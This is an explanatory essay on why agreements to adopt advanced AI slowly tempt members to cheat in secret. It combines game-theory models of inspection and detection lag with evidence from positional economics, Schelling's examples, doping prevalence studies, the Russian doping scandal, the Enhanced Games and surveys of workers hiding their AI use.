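# Agreeing to adopt advanced AI slowly when secret cheating brings status

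## Why an agreement to go slowly tempts people to cheat in secret

A slow shared transition is an agreement by a group to adopt advanced AI gradually and at the same pace. The group could be a village, a profession, a handful of AI companies or most of the world's governments. Some people want such an agreement so that ordinary life survives the arrival of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every task. Others want to give safety research time to keep up. In both cases, each member has a reason to defect, which means secretly going faster than the agreement allows. A defector gets ahead of everyone else and still benefits from their restraint.

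A person may hide an improvement in their own abilities that the group has agreed to forgo (secret enhancement), and a company or state may hide AI development that it has promised to hold back (secret acceleration). The incentive looks much the same in both cases, and economists worked out most of it in studies of arms races, whaling quotas and ice hockey, long before AI made it pressing.

### A slow life, and one person speeding up in private

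The personal case comes from a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, had posted a short essay there called *the other side of the tidal wave*. She put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades at maybe 10 to 20 percent. She felt worse than that figure would explain, because she found it hard to imagine life continuing as before even if everybody lived. Much of what she valued seemed likely to disappear, including writing, explaining things to people, pride in a skill, and friendships in which people can help each other.

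One commenter answered that it would be nicer to go slowly, ending death and pain but letting people work out the rest in their own time, so that a good part of everyday life could stay as it is. But the commenter then saw that somebody could ask the AI for 20 extra IQ points and everything universities taught as of 2023, tell it to keep this secret, and otherwise live the same normal, painless life as everyone else. Instead of supplying the knowledge, the AI could also speed the person up tenfold while nobody was looking, so that they could study on their own.

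Running one's mind faster is the harder form of cheating to police. At ten times normal speed, someone can fit forty hours of study into four hours alone in the evening. The learning is real, so an examiner could question them for a week and find nothing wrong.

A defector who wants status has to hide how they got ahead while letting others see the results. If the defector announced the 20 points, the neighbours would credit the machine for every later success. They might also ask for 20 points themselves, and the lead would vanish within the week. The defector also needs everyone else to carry on slowly, partly because a slow world makes a modest advantage look impressive, and partly because it is a pleasant place to live. Someone who wanted only the knowledge could leave and have it openly, perhaps in one of the separate societies, or bubbles, that the same commenter imagined for people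 who prefer different speeds. Staying and cheating in secret therefore makes sense mainly for someone who wants higher status among these particular people.

Some people in the thread didn't think there was much to protect. A keen chess player wrote that they lose at least nine games in ten to any grandmaster and that a phone now beats the world champion, yet they enjoy the game more than ever because an engine can show afterwards what both sides missed. Another commenter expected people to keep learning skills and showing them off, and mentioned the many competitions that already bar outside help. These are fair points against Grace's gloom, but they hold only if somebody has already solved the cheating problem. The chess player's pleasure depends on an opponent who isn't consulting the engine during the game, and a contest that bars outside help is a small version of a slow, shared transition.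 A commenter who did share Grace's distress enjoyed status games most when everybody agreed to the terms and started on a fairly even footing. Someone who secretly enhances themselves breaks those terms and removes the even footing without the other players knowing.

### Positional goods

The defector gains a positional good, which is something whose value depends on having more of it than others, such as rank or a medal. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), the Cornell University economist Robert Frank credits the term to the economist Fred Hirsch, who introduced it in 1976. Frank explains the idea with two imaginary choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house, which is bigger than everyone else's. The second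 is between four weeks of holiday a year while others get six and two weeks while others get one. Here most people take the four weeks even though others get more, so housing is positional and holiday time mostly isn't.

Survey evidence supports this. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Mea Culpa* cites a 2007 Swedish study by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, which used a random sample and found that income and cars were highly positional on average, unlike leisure and car safety.

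An airbag protects its owner just as well when the neighbour has a better one. An end to death and pain is non-positional in the same way, because being healthy at 150 is no worse if the whole street is healthy too. Cleverness is more like the car itself, which people value partly for how it compares with their neighbours' cars. The LessWrong commenter's plan gives everybody the non-positional goods at once, which leaves rank as nearly the only thing anyone can still gain by cheating. Abundance therefore doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, and may well concentrate it.

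Frank compares the competition for positional goods to an arms race in which two rival nations divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. Each minds being worse armed than the other far more than it minds being poorer, so both pile up weapons, neither is safer, and both have less to live on. If relative standing mattered equally for weapons and consumption, he argues, there would be no race, because the penalty for consuming less than the rival would exactly offset the attraction of having more arms. A nation must still consume less to buy more weapons, which limits how much it arms. Someone who secretly asks a capable AI for 20 IQ points has no such limit, because they give up nothing except a clear conscience.

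Frank's work suggests why people would still care about 20 IQ points in a world that contains a superintelligence, which is that local rank matters most. He cites Neumark and Postlewaite, who found that a woman was 16 to 25 percent more likely than others to look for paid work if her sister's husband earned more than her own. She was comparing herself with her sister, not with billionaires. People in a slow society would likewise compare themselves with each other rather than with the AI.

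A harder objection is that the victims suffer only envy, which is a poor reason to forbid anything. Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, gives the example of job candidates whose expensive tailored suits make everyone else's decent suits count for less. His *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that many positional losses bring large, tangible costs as well as bad feelings, and so meet John Stuart Mill's condition that the state may restrain a citizen only to prevent harm to others. Losing a job to a secretly enhanced rival is one such cost. *Assume the Positional*, a critical comment on Frank, accepts that positional scarcity is real but argues that various mechanisms already reduce the waste and that he overstates the case for government action.

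That criticism has some force against taxes on big houses, but less against a slow shared transition, where the members chose the restraint themselves and the defector broke a promise. Still, the promise is easier for some people than for others. The LessWrong commenter thought it would feel unfair to require people with low IQs to stay that way when the AI could raise their IQs on request. The same commenter worried that people would also lose something if everyone were raised to the same level, because they rely on their differences. One friend usually makes the jokes, and another usually decides when the rest hesitate. If a group freezes everyone's abilities, the members who started with the least give up the most, and they will have the most sympathetic reasons for cheating.

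### Hockey helmets

People can sincerely want a rule and still break it. In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic example, hockey players skate without helmets when they can choose, yet in secret ballots they almost always favour a rule that makes helmets compulsory (Taipei Times, 2005). *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with a Newsweek report on Teddy Green, a Boston player whose brain was injured by a stick. According to the report, players went without helmets partly out of vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets would put them at a disadvantage. One player called it foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league forced them all to. Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, swore that he would wear one whatever anybody said, but Schelling writes that Boston television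 viewers know he doesn't.

A hockey player can vote for a rule requiring helmets and play without one the same evening without contradicting himself. The vote decides what everyone does, but when he leaves his helmet off, he is choosing only for himself, given what the others do. A member of a society that has agreed to adopt AI slowly is in the same position when he argues for the agreement in public and asks the AI for a favour in secret.

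Unlike secret enhancement, playing hockey without a helmet is visible to everyone in the stands. Schelling notes that some choices, like resigning in protest, are visible by nature, while people can reveal or conceal others, such as a loaded gun or a vaccination scar. Still others, like fouling a public pond, may be both invisible and impossible to reveal. Secret enhancement is closest to the pond, because a vaccinated person can show a scar, but a person who has never asked the AI for anything has no similar proof. Schelling also notes that enforcement usually depends on whether a group can monitor individuals or only totals. A society that adopts AI slowly might notice that its exam results have risen gradually over ten years without knowing whose results had improved.

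### The temptation as a game

Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Ben, have agreed to live slowly. The illustrative points below measure how good each person's life is, including their rank. Anna's points come first in each cell.

| | Ben goes slowly | Ben cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna goes slowly** | 10, 10 | 5, 15 |
| **Anna cheats** | 15, 5 | 6, 6 |

If Ben goes slowly, Anna gets 15 by cheating and 10 by keeping her word. If Ben cheats, she gets 6 by cheating and 5 by keeping her word. She does better by cheating whatever he does, and the same is true for him. Both therefore cheat and get 6 each, when they could have had 10 by keeping their word. This fits Schelling's description of a prisoner's dilemma: each player has a choice that is best whatever the other does, each wishes the other would make the opposite choice, and both would be better off if both made the choice neither wants to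 make.

Two slow neighbours have 20 points between them. If Anna alone cheats, the total stays at 20 because she gains five points and Ben loses five, as one would expect if the prize is rank. If Ben then cheats too, he gains one point, Anna loses nine, and the total drops to 12. A lone defector can therefore say, with some truth, that one secret enhancement leaves the group as a whole no worse off. Every defector can make the same claim, but it stops being true as more people cheat.

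The same numbers extend to a large group. If x is the share of the others who go slowly, and payoffs change linearly between the cells of the table, a slow member gets 5 + 5x and a cheat gets 6 + 9x.

| Share going slowly | Slow member gets | Cheat gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 14.1 | 9.96 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 20% | 6 | 7.8 | 7.44 |
| 0% | 5 | 6 | 6 |

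(In the top row, 15 is what the first defector would get. In the bottom row, 5 is what a last honest member would get.)

The more people keep the agreement, the greater the reward for cheating, so success at keeping it also increases the pressure to break it. Cheating is worth five points in a fully honest group and one point in a group of cheats. Schelling describes a similar case, in which the advantage of staying out grows as more people join.

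Schelling asks how small a coalition can be and still gain from its own restraint while everyone outside does as they please. In the table, the answer is a little over a fifth of the group. Above that share, slow members do better than the 6 points they would get if everyone raced, so going slowly can remain worthwhile despite a fair amount of hidden cheating. They will resent the cheats, though, who do better still.

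### What one inspection has to achieve

The usual remedy is verification, which covers any means by which parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. Suppose the group inspects Anna once, and the inspection finds a cheat with probability p. Let s be what she gains if the inspector misses it and F what she loses if the inspector finds it, both measured against an honest life. Her expected gain from cheating is

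(1 − p)s − pF.

Cheating stops paying once this is zero or less. Rearranging gives

p ≥ s/(s + F).

In the game above, s is 5. If the only penalty is that Ben starts cheating too, Anna drops from 10 to 6, so F is 4 and the inspection must succeed at least about 56 percent of the time. In theory, a group can make up for poor inspectors with harsher penalties. A penalty of 20 points lowers the required success rate to 20 percent, and a penalty of 95 points lowers it to 5 percent.

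In practice, the penalty can't be raised very far. People won't join an agreement that might ruin them, and a group of neighbours may be unwilling to ruin anyone. A larger advantage from cheating also requires more reliable inspection, and a sufficiently capable AI could offer far more than a five-point advantage. If s is 45 and F is 5, the inspection has to succeed nine times in ten.

Inspectors also accuse innocent people, and a test good enough to deter cheating can still flag more honest members than cheats. In a society of 1,000 people with ten cheats, a test that catches 60 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest members would catch six cheats and flag about fifty honest people. Only about one in nine of the accused would be guilty, and the rest may have no way to clear themselves.

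### Cheating that takes time to discover

Anna and Ben live next door to each other for years, so Ben can respond if Anna cheats. The standard result for repeated games is that the fear of losing future cooperation can hold people to an agreement without an outside enforcer. Secret cheating weakens this deterrent by delaying the response. The time between the start of cheating and its discovery by others is called the detection lag.

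Suppose Anna starts to cheat and Ben finds out after k rounds. Until then, he keeps living slowly. Once he knows, he cheats too, and they stay at 6 points each from then on. Ben's life is worse before he finds out, so the calculation must also assume that he can't tell why. That is plausible for a loss of rank, because he can see that Anna is doing very well and that people ask her opinion more often than his, and conclude that she is talented or that he is getting old.

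Let d be the discount factor, the worth today of a point that arrives one round later. With d at 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 now and a point two rounds away 0.81. If Anna keeps the agreement forever, her total is

10/(1 − d).

If she cheats, she gets 15 for k rounds and 6 from then on, which comes to

[15(1 − d^k) + 6d^k]/(1 − d).

Restraint holds if the honest total is at least as large:

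10 ≥ 15 − 9d^k, which means d^k ≥ 5/9.

At d = 0.9, an honest life is worth 100 points. Cheating is worth about 96.9 points with a lag of five rounds and about 102.2 with a lag of six, so Anna cheats only in the second case.

| Discount factor d | Longest lag at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 rounds |
| 0.9 | 5 rounds |
| 0.95 | 11 rounds |
| 0.99 | 58 rounds |

The fraction is 5/9, as in the single inspection, because d^k, the share of Anna's total weight on the future that falls after discovery, replaces the inspector's chance of success in the calculation. Long delays before discovery matter less when people are patient, because most of what they care about comes afterward. People who expect the whole arrangement to collapse or become irrelevant in a few years behave like impatient people, whatever their temperament, because they have little future to lose. One person who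 replied to Grace had more or less given up on plans longer than five years because of AI. A group of people who think like that would have trouble keeping any agreement of this kind.

Suppose instead that each round of cheating has the same chance q of being discovered when the round ends. Restraint then holds when q is at least 5(1 − d)/(4d), which is about 14 percent per round at d = 0.9. This is much lower than the 56 percent needed with a single inspection, because Anna has to avoid discovery in every round. At 14 percent per round, she has only about a 22 percent chance of remaining undetected after ten rounds.

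All of this assumes that discovery wipes out the lead, which is optimistic. Nobody can unlearn a degree, and taking 20 IQ points away from someone by force would be ugly. Suppose Anna keeps some advantage after Ben finds out, and her life is then worth 8 points instead of 6. The condition tightens to d^k ≥ 5/7, and at d = 0.9 the longest safe lag falls from five rounds to three. If she keeps enough for a life worth 10, she has nothing to fear from discovery, so no detection lag, however short, will deter her.

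### How one cheat becomes many

Few people are as calculating as Anna. Many keep an agreement because the others do, and stop when they begin to feel like fools. This makes a group vulnerable to unravelling, in which each discovered or suspected cheat leads others to stop complying until the agreement collapses.

Suppose an agreement has ten members with different amounts of patience. The least patient is already cheating in secret. The second will abandon the agreement on learning of one cheater, the third on learning of two, and so on up to the most loyal, who holds out until the other nine have gone. If the first cheater is discovered, the second member leaves, which brings the number of cheaters to two and prompts the third to leave, and so on until all ten have abandoned the agreement. But if the third member would wait for three cheaters instead of two, the process stops at two, and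 the other eight continue to adopt AI slowly. The two groups are almost identical in character, and nobody could have told them apart beforehand.

When cheating is secret, a halt in its spread is fragile. Suppose the member of the sturdier group who seemed most loyal has been cheating all along and is also exposed. The group then has three known cheats, which is enough to lead the rest to break the agreement too. A false accusation would have the same effect if people believed it, and a test that flags eight honest people for every cheat will produce many false accusations.

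Schelling illustrates this problem with reading lamps. Everyone needs 100 watts to read and has a 60-watt bulb, and a neighbour's bulb is worth half as much as one's own. A reader has 120 watts when both neighbours' lamps are on, but only 90 when one is. If the readers sit in a circle, everyone can read as long as everyone keeps their lamp on. If they sit in a line, the two people at the ends can't read, so they switch off their lamps. Then their neighbours can't read either and do the same, until the room is dark. The collapse starts because the people at the ends get too little light, not because anyone is greedier. An agreement to go slowly can unravel in the same way, starting with the members who get too little out of it, which is another reason to worry about those who start with least.

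A group in this condition can look healthy from outside. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* traces the idea to Schelling's models of segregated neighbourhoods, whose make-up can shift rapidly between seemingly steady states. Years of good compliance are therefore weak evidence that the agreement is safe, especially when the count of cheats includes only those who were caught.

### Rank among neighbours, disaster among developers

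The LessWrong commenter assumes that the AI is safe and does what people ask. When someone cheats in that world, the others lose their rank and, if cheating spreads, a way of life. That loss is real but survivable, and some people in the thread would hardly have called it a loss, since they were looking forward to fast adoption.

AI developers, by contrast, may agree on pacing, which means developing AI no faster than safety allows, because nobody yet knows whether the next system is safe. A developer that secretly goes back to racing at full speed takes rank and market share from the others, and may also cause a disaster that harms everyone, including people who never signed the agreement.

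The danger makes restraint easier to some extent, since the cheat would suffer too. Suppose each cheating developer adds an independent chance r of a disaster that leaves everybody with zero, and the other payoffs stay the same. A lone cheat then expects 15(1 − r), which is more than the 10 it would get by staying honest whenever r is below one in three. So a purely selfish developer would accept nearly a one-third chance of destroying everything, itself included, to gain the lead. At 15 percent, the middle of Grace's range for extinction, it still expects 12.75 from cheating.

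When r is between one in six and one in three, a developer gains by cheating if the other holds back, but does worse by cheating if the other is cheating too. With r at 20 percent, a lone cheat expects 12 points, but two cheats expect 3.84 each, slightly less than the 4 that either would get by holding back while the other cheats. If each could see what the other was doing, one of them would stop, but in secret each can go ahead believing it is the only one cheating.

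These calculations also assume that the developers agree on r, which they don't. A developer that believes the risk is 5 percent has much more reason to cheat than one that believes it is 40 percent, so the developer most likely to defect is the one most confident that nothing will go wrong. It may be right, but if it is wrong, there will be no later rounds in which the others can punish it, and the analysis of detection lags depends on those rounds. The economists Fudenberg and Koh have modelled AI companies that try to pace one another under similar conditions.

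Schelling remarked of whaling that some goods depend on how many people restrain themselves, and others on how many don't. If enough ships hunt without limit, restraint isn't worthwhile no matter how many other whalers practice it. A village that agrees to go slowly can survive even if only a fifth of its people keep the agreement. With a sufficiently dangerous AI, one defector may be too many, and one reply to Grace argued that after enough delay, somebody somewhere will work out how to build it in a basement.

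The developers' version is also harder to monitor. A person who cheats for status has to show the results to gain it, and a neighbour who suddenly does too well gives the others reason to suspect cheating. A state that wants a hidden system for its own use doesn't have to reveal it until it decides to use it.

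## Doping in elite sport

Elite sport is the best-measured case of secret enhancement under an agreed ban. Athletes who dope use drugs or methods that their sport forbids to gain a positional good, since a race has one winner however fast everyone runs. Like the defector in a slow society, they want people to see the result but not how they got it. Athletes, unlike Anna and Ben, face professional inspectors, and researchers have tried several ways to count the cheats those inspectors miss.

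### Tests and the biological passport

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) keeps the list of banned substances and methods, and accredits the laboratories that analyse athletes' samples. In an ordinary test, a laboratory searches urine or blood for a banned substance. A negative result covers only a short period, because the body clears most drugs. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* that laboratories also accept missing some cheats to avoid accusing innocent athletes.

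Cycling introduced a second approach, the athlete biological passport, in 2009, and athletics followed in 2011. Testers take samples from an athlete over several years, and software works out what is normal for that person. Experts then look for changes that doping would explain, some of which last longer than the drug itself. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Athlete Biological Passport*, a guide for athletes, gives the formula for one blood value, called the OFF score:

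OFF = 10 × haemoglobin − 60 × √(reticulocyte %)

Haemoglobin carries oxygen, and reticulocytes are newly formed red blood cells. An athlete with 15 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre and 1 percent reticulocytes scores 90. A transfusion adds red cells, and the body then makes fewer of its own, so haemoglobin rises while reticulocytes fall. An athlete with 16.5 grams and 0.5 percent would score about 123.

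Altitude training, dehydration and blood loss can also change the score, so three experts review an unusual value. They can drop the case or ask for more tests. They can find the athlete guilty only if all three agree that doping is the only possible explanation.

Ben, who put Anna's success down to talent, could have used something like a biological passport. It compares athletes' measurements with their own earlier ones, so talent alone doesn't make someone look suspicious. This requires measuring everyone regularly for years, including the people who never cheat.

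### Asking athletes without learning who doped

In 2011, WADA invited researchers to survey athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. Athletes have good reason to lie about doping, so the researchers used randomised response, a method in which chance decides who answers the sensitive question and only the respondent knows whether they were asked to answer it.

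*Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) gives the wording of the survey questions. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether the birthday fell in the first half of the year. If the date was the 11th or later, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only the yes or no, not which question the athlete had answered.

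They could still work out the total. Out of 100 athletes, about 33 should get the birthday question, and about half of those, or 17, should say yes. Suppose 46 athletes say yes altogether. The other 29 must come from the 67 who got the doping question, and 29 out of 67 is about 43 percent. If y is the share of yes answers and D is the share who doped, then

y = 1/6 + 2D/3, so D = 1.5(y − 1/6).

In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), the psychologist Rolf Ulrich and colleagues used surveys of 2,167 athletes to estimate that 43.6 percent of those in Daegu and 57.1 percent of those in Doha had doped in the past year. Only 0.5 percent of the drug tests in Daegu and 3.6 percent of those in Doha were positive, according to the University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works. A test covers a much shorter period than a year, so many of these athletes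 may have had no detectable traces left when they were tested.

### Why the estimate is disputed

The researchers had tried a second method at the same events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one admitting to doping, and reported only how many were true. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) analysed these answers in *Hidden figures* and estimated that 21.2 percent of athletes at Daegu and 10.6 percent at Doha had doped.

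They also suggested how the first method could have gone wrong. In some countries many births go unrecorded, and people who don't know their exact birth date often write January 1 on forms. An athlete who thinks of somebody with that birthday gets the harmless question and says yes. If one athlete in ten did so, a true doping rate of about 35 percent would come out as 44 percent. Athletes could also pick a birthday that led to the harmless question, to avoid the subject without lying. If they all did that, half would say yes, and the formula would give 50 percent even if nobody had doped.

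Both 2011 estimates are uncomfortably close to 50 percent. Petróczi and colleagues cite a similar study of British club athletes, in which the birthday question gave 55.4 percent and the counting method gave 12.8 percent. It would be odd if doping were more common among club athletes than among world championship athletes.

But the counting method produced an implausible result too. In Doha, the researchers also asked about vitamins and other supplements, which athletes have no reason to hide. The first method put supplement use at about 70 percent, in line with other studies, while the counting method put it at 8.6 percent. Petróczi and colleagues suggest that athletes may have misunderstood the question. But in 653 doping-control records, they found that about 37 percent of the athletes had declared supplements taken in just the previous few days.

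Ulrich and colleagues think athletes lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads. After allowing for this, they estimated from the same answers that at least 36.7 percent of athletes in Daegu and 39.9 percent in Doha had doped. From the first survey, they cautiously estimate at least 30 percent in Daegu and 45 percent in Doha.

Blood samples offer a check that doesn't depend on athletes answering a questionnaire honestly. Faiss and colleagues compared blood values from the Daegu championships with those expected from clean athletes, and estimated that 18 percent of the endurance athletes had doped their blood. That figure excludes steroids and many other drugs. For the championships as a whole, any estimate from a fifth to two fifths of athletes doping seems defensible.

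Newer studies of broader groups give lower estimates. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, pooled surveys that used methods of this kind. They estimated that 14.1 percent of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year and 22.6 percent had doped at some point in their lives. These estimates are uncertain too, because in the surveys where the original researchers checked, an average of 29 percent of respondents hadn't followed the instructions.

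*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an anonymous online survey in 2020 that asked athletes directly about doping. Between 6.5 and 9.2 percent of the 1,398 respondents reported breaking the rules in the past year. The most common substance was cannabis, used in competition, and only 2.9 percent reported using anything in the categories that athletes typically use just to dope. People who dope are presumably less willing to admit it when asked directly, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

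| Athletes | Method | Estimated past-year doping | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daegu, 2011 | Birthday or doping question | 43.6% | Ulrich and colleagues |
| Daegu, 2011 | Number of true statements | 21.2% | Petróczi and colleagues |
| Daegu, 2011, endurance events | Blood values | 18% (blood doping only) | Faiss and colleagues |
| Competitive athletes, multi-sport samples | Pooled indirect surveys | 14.1% | Sagoe and colleagues |
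| US elite athletes, 2020 | Direct questions | 6.5–9.2% | Davoren and colleagues |

By any of these estimates, testers miss most of the cheating. Sagoe and colleagues put the annual rate of positive tests at about 1 percent. If 14 percent of athletes dope in a year, testing catches roughly one in fourteen of them, and fewer if some positives come from accidental use. In the United States in 2021, 32 of the 3,229 athletes tested received a sanction, also about 1 percent.

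### A game between two cyclists

Scientific American's *The Doping Game* puts money on the choice that a professional cyclist faces. A year of racing is worth $1 million to him, and winning the Tour de France is worth $10 million. If his rival is clean, a doper wins unless the testers catch him. They do so 10 percent of the time, and that costs him $1 million. In millions of dollars, doping against a clean rival is therefore worth

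0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9,

compared with 1 for staying clean. If the rival dopes as well, the cyclist can expect only

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

Staying clean is worth even less if the rival dopes, because a team may drop a clean rider who can't keep up. So the rider dopes whether or not his rival does.

In the example, a reform then raises the chance of getting caught to 90 percent and the cost of being caught to $5 million. Doping against a clean rival now brings an expected loss of $3.5 million (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5), and doping against another doper brings an expected loss of $4.4 million. Staying clean becomes the better choice in both cases, and since fewer teams now need dopers, a clean rider has less reason to fear losing his job.

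Because both changes happen at once here, it is hard to tell how much each contributes. If the chance of getting caught stayed at 10 percent, the penalty would have to reach $80 million to make doping unprofitable. With the $5 million penalty, testers would need to catch 60 percent of dopers. The surveys suggest they catch one in fourteen. At that rate, the penalty would have to be well over $100 million, which no sport could collect from a cyclist.

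The game therefore predicts that nearly everyone dopes. But even by the highest estimate for Daegu, most athletes kept the rules in a year when breaking them carried little risk. Part of the explanation is that few athletes could gain $10 million from one injection. Others may care about their health, want to win honestly, or think they should keep their promises. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to maintain an agreement with imperfect inspectors, although athletes who comply still lose some medals to those who cheat.

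Economists disagree about whether harsher penalties would help. In the inspection condition for Anna, a larger penalty could make up for a weaker test, but that assumed an inspector who always punishes a positive result. *Doping, the inspection game, and bayesian enforcement* (2014), by the economist Roland Kirstein, lets the enforcer decide what to do with a test that may be wrong. If the penalty were so frightening that hardly anyone doped, most positive results would be mistakes, and an enforcer who cares about getting cases right would stop punishing people for them. Athletes would then have a reason to dope again. Kirstein concludes that imperfect tests can't deter everybody and that raising the penalty doesn't increase compliance. Better tests would solve this problem because they make a positive result easier to believe.

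There is too little evidence to tell whether stricter anti-doping measures have reduced doping. Faiss and colleagues expected blood doping to fall after athletics adopted the biological passport in 2011. They estimated that 18 percent of endurance athletes were blood doping that year and 15 percent in 2013, a difference that could be due to chance. Two years may also be too short for the passport to have an effect, because it depends on long records. WADA doubled the standard ban for deliberate doping from two years to four in 2015, but as of 2023 Ulrich and colleagues were still calling for a repeat of the 2011 survey at current championships.

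### When the enforcer cheats

All of these calculations depend on the inspector being honest. In Russia, the people responsible for catching dopers protected them instead. The Canadian law professor Richard McLaren, who investigated for WADA, reported in 2016 that more than 1,000 Russian athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in or benefited from a cover-up between 2011 and 2015. The sports ministry chose which athletes to protect, and the WADA-accredited laboratory in Moscow reported their positive samples as negative. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the security service helped swap samples. The Russian government denied that the state had run a doping programme.

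The same laboratory analysed the blood samples behind the 15 percent estimate for the 2013 World Championships in Moscow. The fraud that came to light mainly involved urine samples, so the blood values may be accurate, but half of the best before-and-after comparison in athletics still comes from a laboratory that was covering up doping at the time.

Insiders exposed the programme. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began telling WADA about it in 2010. He and his wife Yuliya, an 800-metre runner who had doped, later gave their evidence to the German broadcaster ARD, including conversations she had secretly recorded. ARD broadcast the evidence in December 2014. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow laboratory, then left for the United States and described the Sochi operation to *The New York Times* in May 2016. McLaren's team examined stored sample bottles only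 after Rodchenkov's account appeared, and found physical signs of tampering.

The detection lag between Stepanov's first warning and the broadcast was more than four years, even though elite sport is one of the most heavily tested activities in the world. More tests would have helped little while the results passed through the Moscow laboratory. The cheating continued during the clean-up. When Russia handed over the laboratory's data in 2019, WADA found that somebody had deleted and altered records. The Court of Arbitration for Sport responded in 2020 by barring Russia from competing under its own name and flag for two years.

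A country that joins an agreement to adopt advanced AI slowly could be in the same position if it inspects its own AI companies. It would have a motive to ignore cheating and control over the evidence. The other members would depend heavily on whistleblowers like Stepanov being willing to talk and having somewhere safe to go.

### A contest for people who dope openly

Some critics of the ban would rather let athletes dope openly in a separate competition. The first large attempt, the Enhanced Games, took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026. Forty-two athletes competed, mostly in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. Muller (2026) reported in *Enhanced Games* that, according to the organisers, 38 of them had taken banned substances under medical supervision over eight weeks. Winning an event paid $250,000, and beating a world record paid another $1 million.

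The organisers had predicted several world records, but only one was beaten, unofficially. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, who had never won a medal in four Olympics, swam the 50-metre freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. He also wore a type of swimsuit that the Olympics has long banned, so nobody can say how much the drugs contributed to that margin. The British swimmer Ben Proud missed the 50-metre butterfly record by 0.05 seconds.

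*Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (Front Office Sports, 2026) reports that three of the winners, the sprinters Fred Kerley and Tristan Evelyn and the swimmer Hunter Armstrong, said they hadn't doped. Kerley won the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, which would have put him last in the Olympic final two years earlier. These results don't show that the drugs are ineffective, because Kerley is a former world champion and most of the men he beat had never been close to his level.

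World Aquatics, which governs swimming, called the event a "circus, built on short-cuts", and had announced in 2025 that it would ban people who took part in such competitions. WADA warned that participants risked breaking its rules. Sports federations refuse to recognise the records. Max Martin, chief executive of the company behind the Games, told Front Office Sports that the federations were right to refuse, since the athletes had competed under different rules.

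Nobody yet knows whether the Enhanced Games have reduced secret doping in ordinary sport. The surveys pooled by Sagoe and colleagues end in 2022, so they can't show an effect either way. *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games* (Stewart, 2026) reports Armstrong as saying that eight swimmers from the US national team, including world champions and Olympic gold medallists, had asked him how to enter the next Games. But Armstrong raced without drugs and got paid for it, and the eight may want to do the same. Proud, who received no prize money for his Olympic silver medal in 2024, reportedly won $522,000 at the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas.

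Separation by speed may also not draw off the athletes who matter most. A secret doper wants people to believe that he is the best in the world without drugs, and an open contest can't give him that, however much it pays. Powerlifting has had both tested and untested federations for decades, yet the tested ones still catch lifters who could have competed openly elsewhere. The Games seem more likely to attract athletes who want money, or who are near the end of their careers and have little to lose in ordinary competition.

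The Games could even increase secret doping. According to *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement*, the company sells many of the substances to the public, and its promotional material has cited high assumed rates of doping to suggest that many athletes already dope in secret. That suggestion may persuade an athlete who stays clean only because he thinks his rivals do. If enough such athletes believed the 57 percent figure from Doha, they might start doping and help make it true, even if the real figure in 2011 was 11 percent.

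## Hidden use of AI in study, work and chess

Hidden use of AI is the closest thing people can already do to what the LessWrong commenter imagined, which was to get the knowledge and tell nobody. It is easier than doping in sport, which takes a supplier and often a needle, because a student can get a chatbot to do their coursework in a browser tab and no blood test will detect it. Athletes also know that doping breaks the rules, while many offices and university courses allow AI or have no clear policy, so people who keep quiet about using it aren't always breaking a promise.

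### How many people keep quiet

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reported in 2025 that 57 percent of these workers said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

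That figure covers a wide range of behaviour. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* describes the same 57 percent as workers who weren't transparent about using AI or avoided revealing it, and gives 51 percent for Australia. KPMG's country summaries count people who had presented AI-generated content as their own. They give 50 percent for the United States (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025) and 87 percent for China (*Trust, attitudes and use of AI*, 2025). Someone who doesn't mention that a chatbot wrote a routine email could say yes to either question, and so could someone who lies to a client about who wrote a report. Almost half of employees worldwide admitted to breaking company policy on AI, but that includes pasting confidential information into public chatbots, which has little to do with status.

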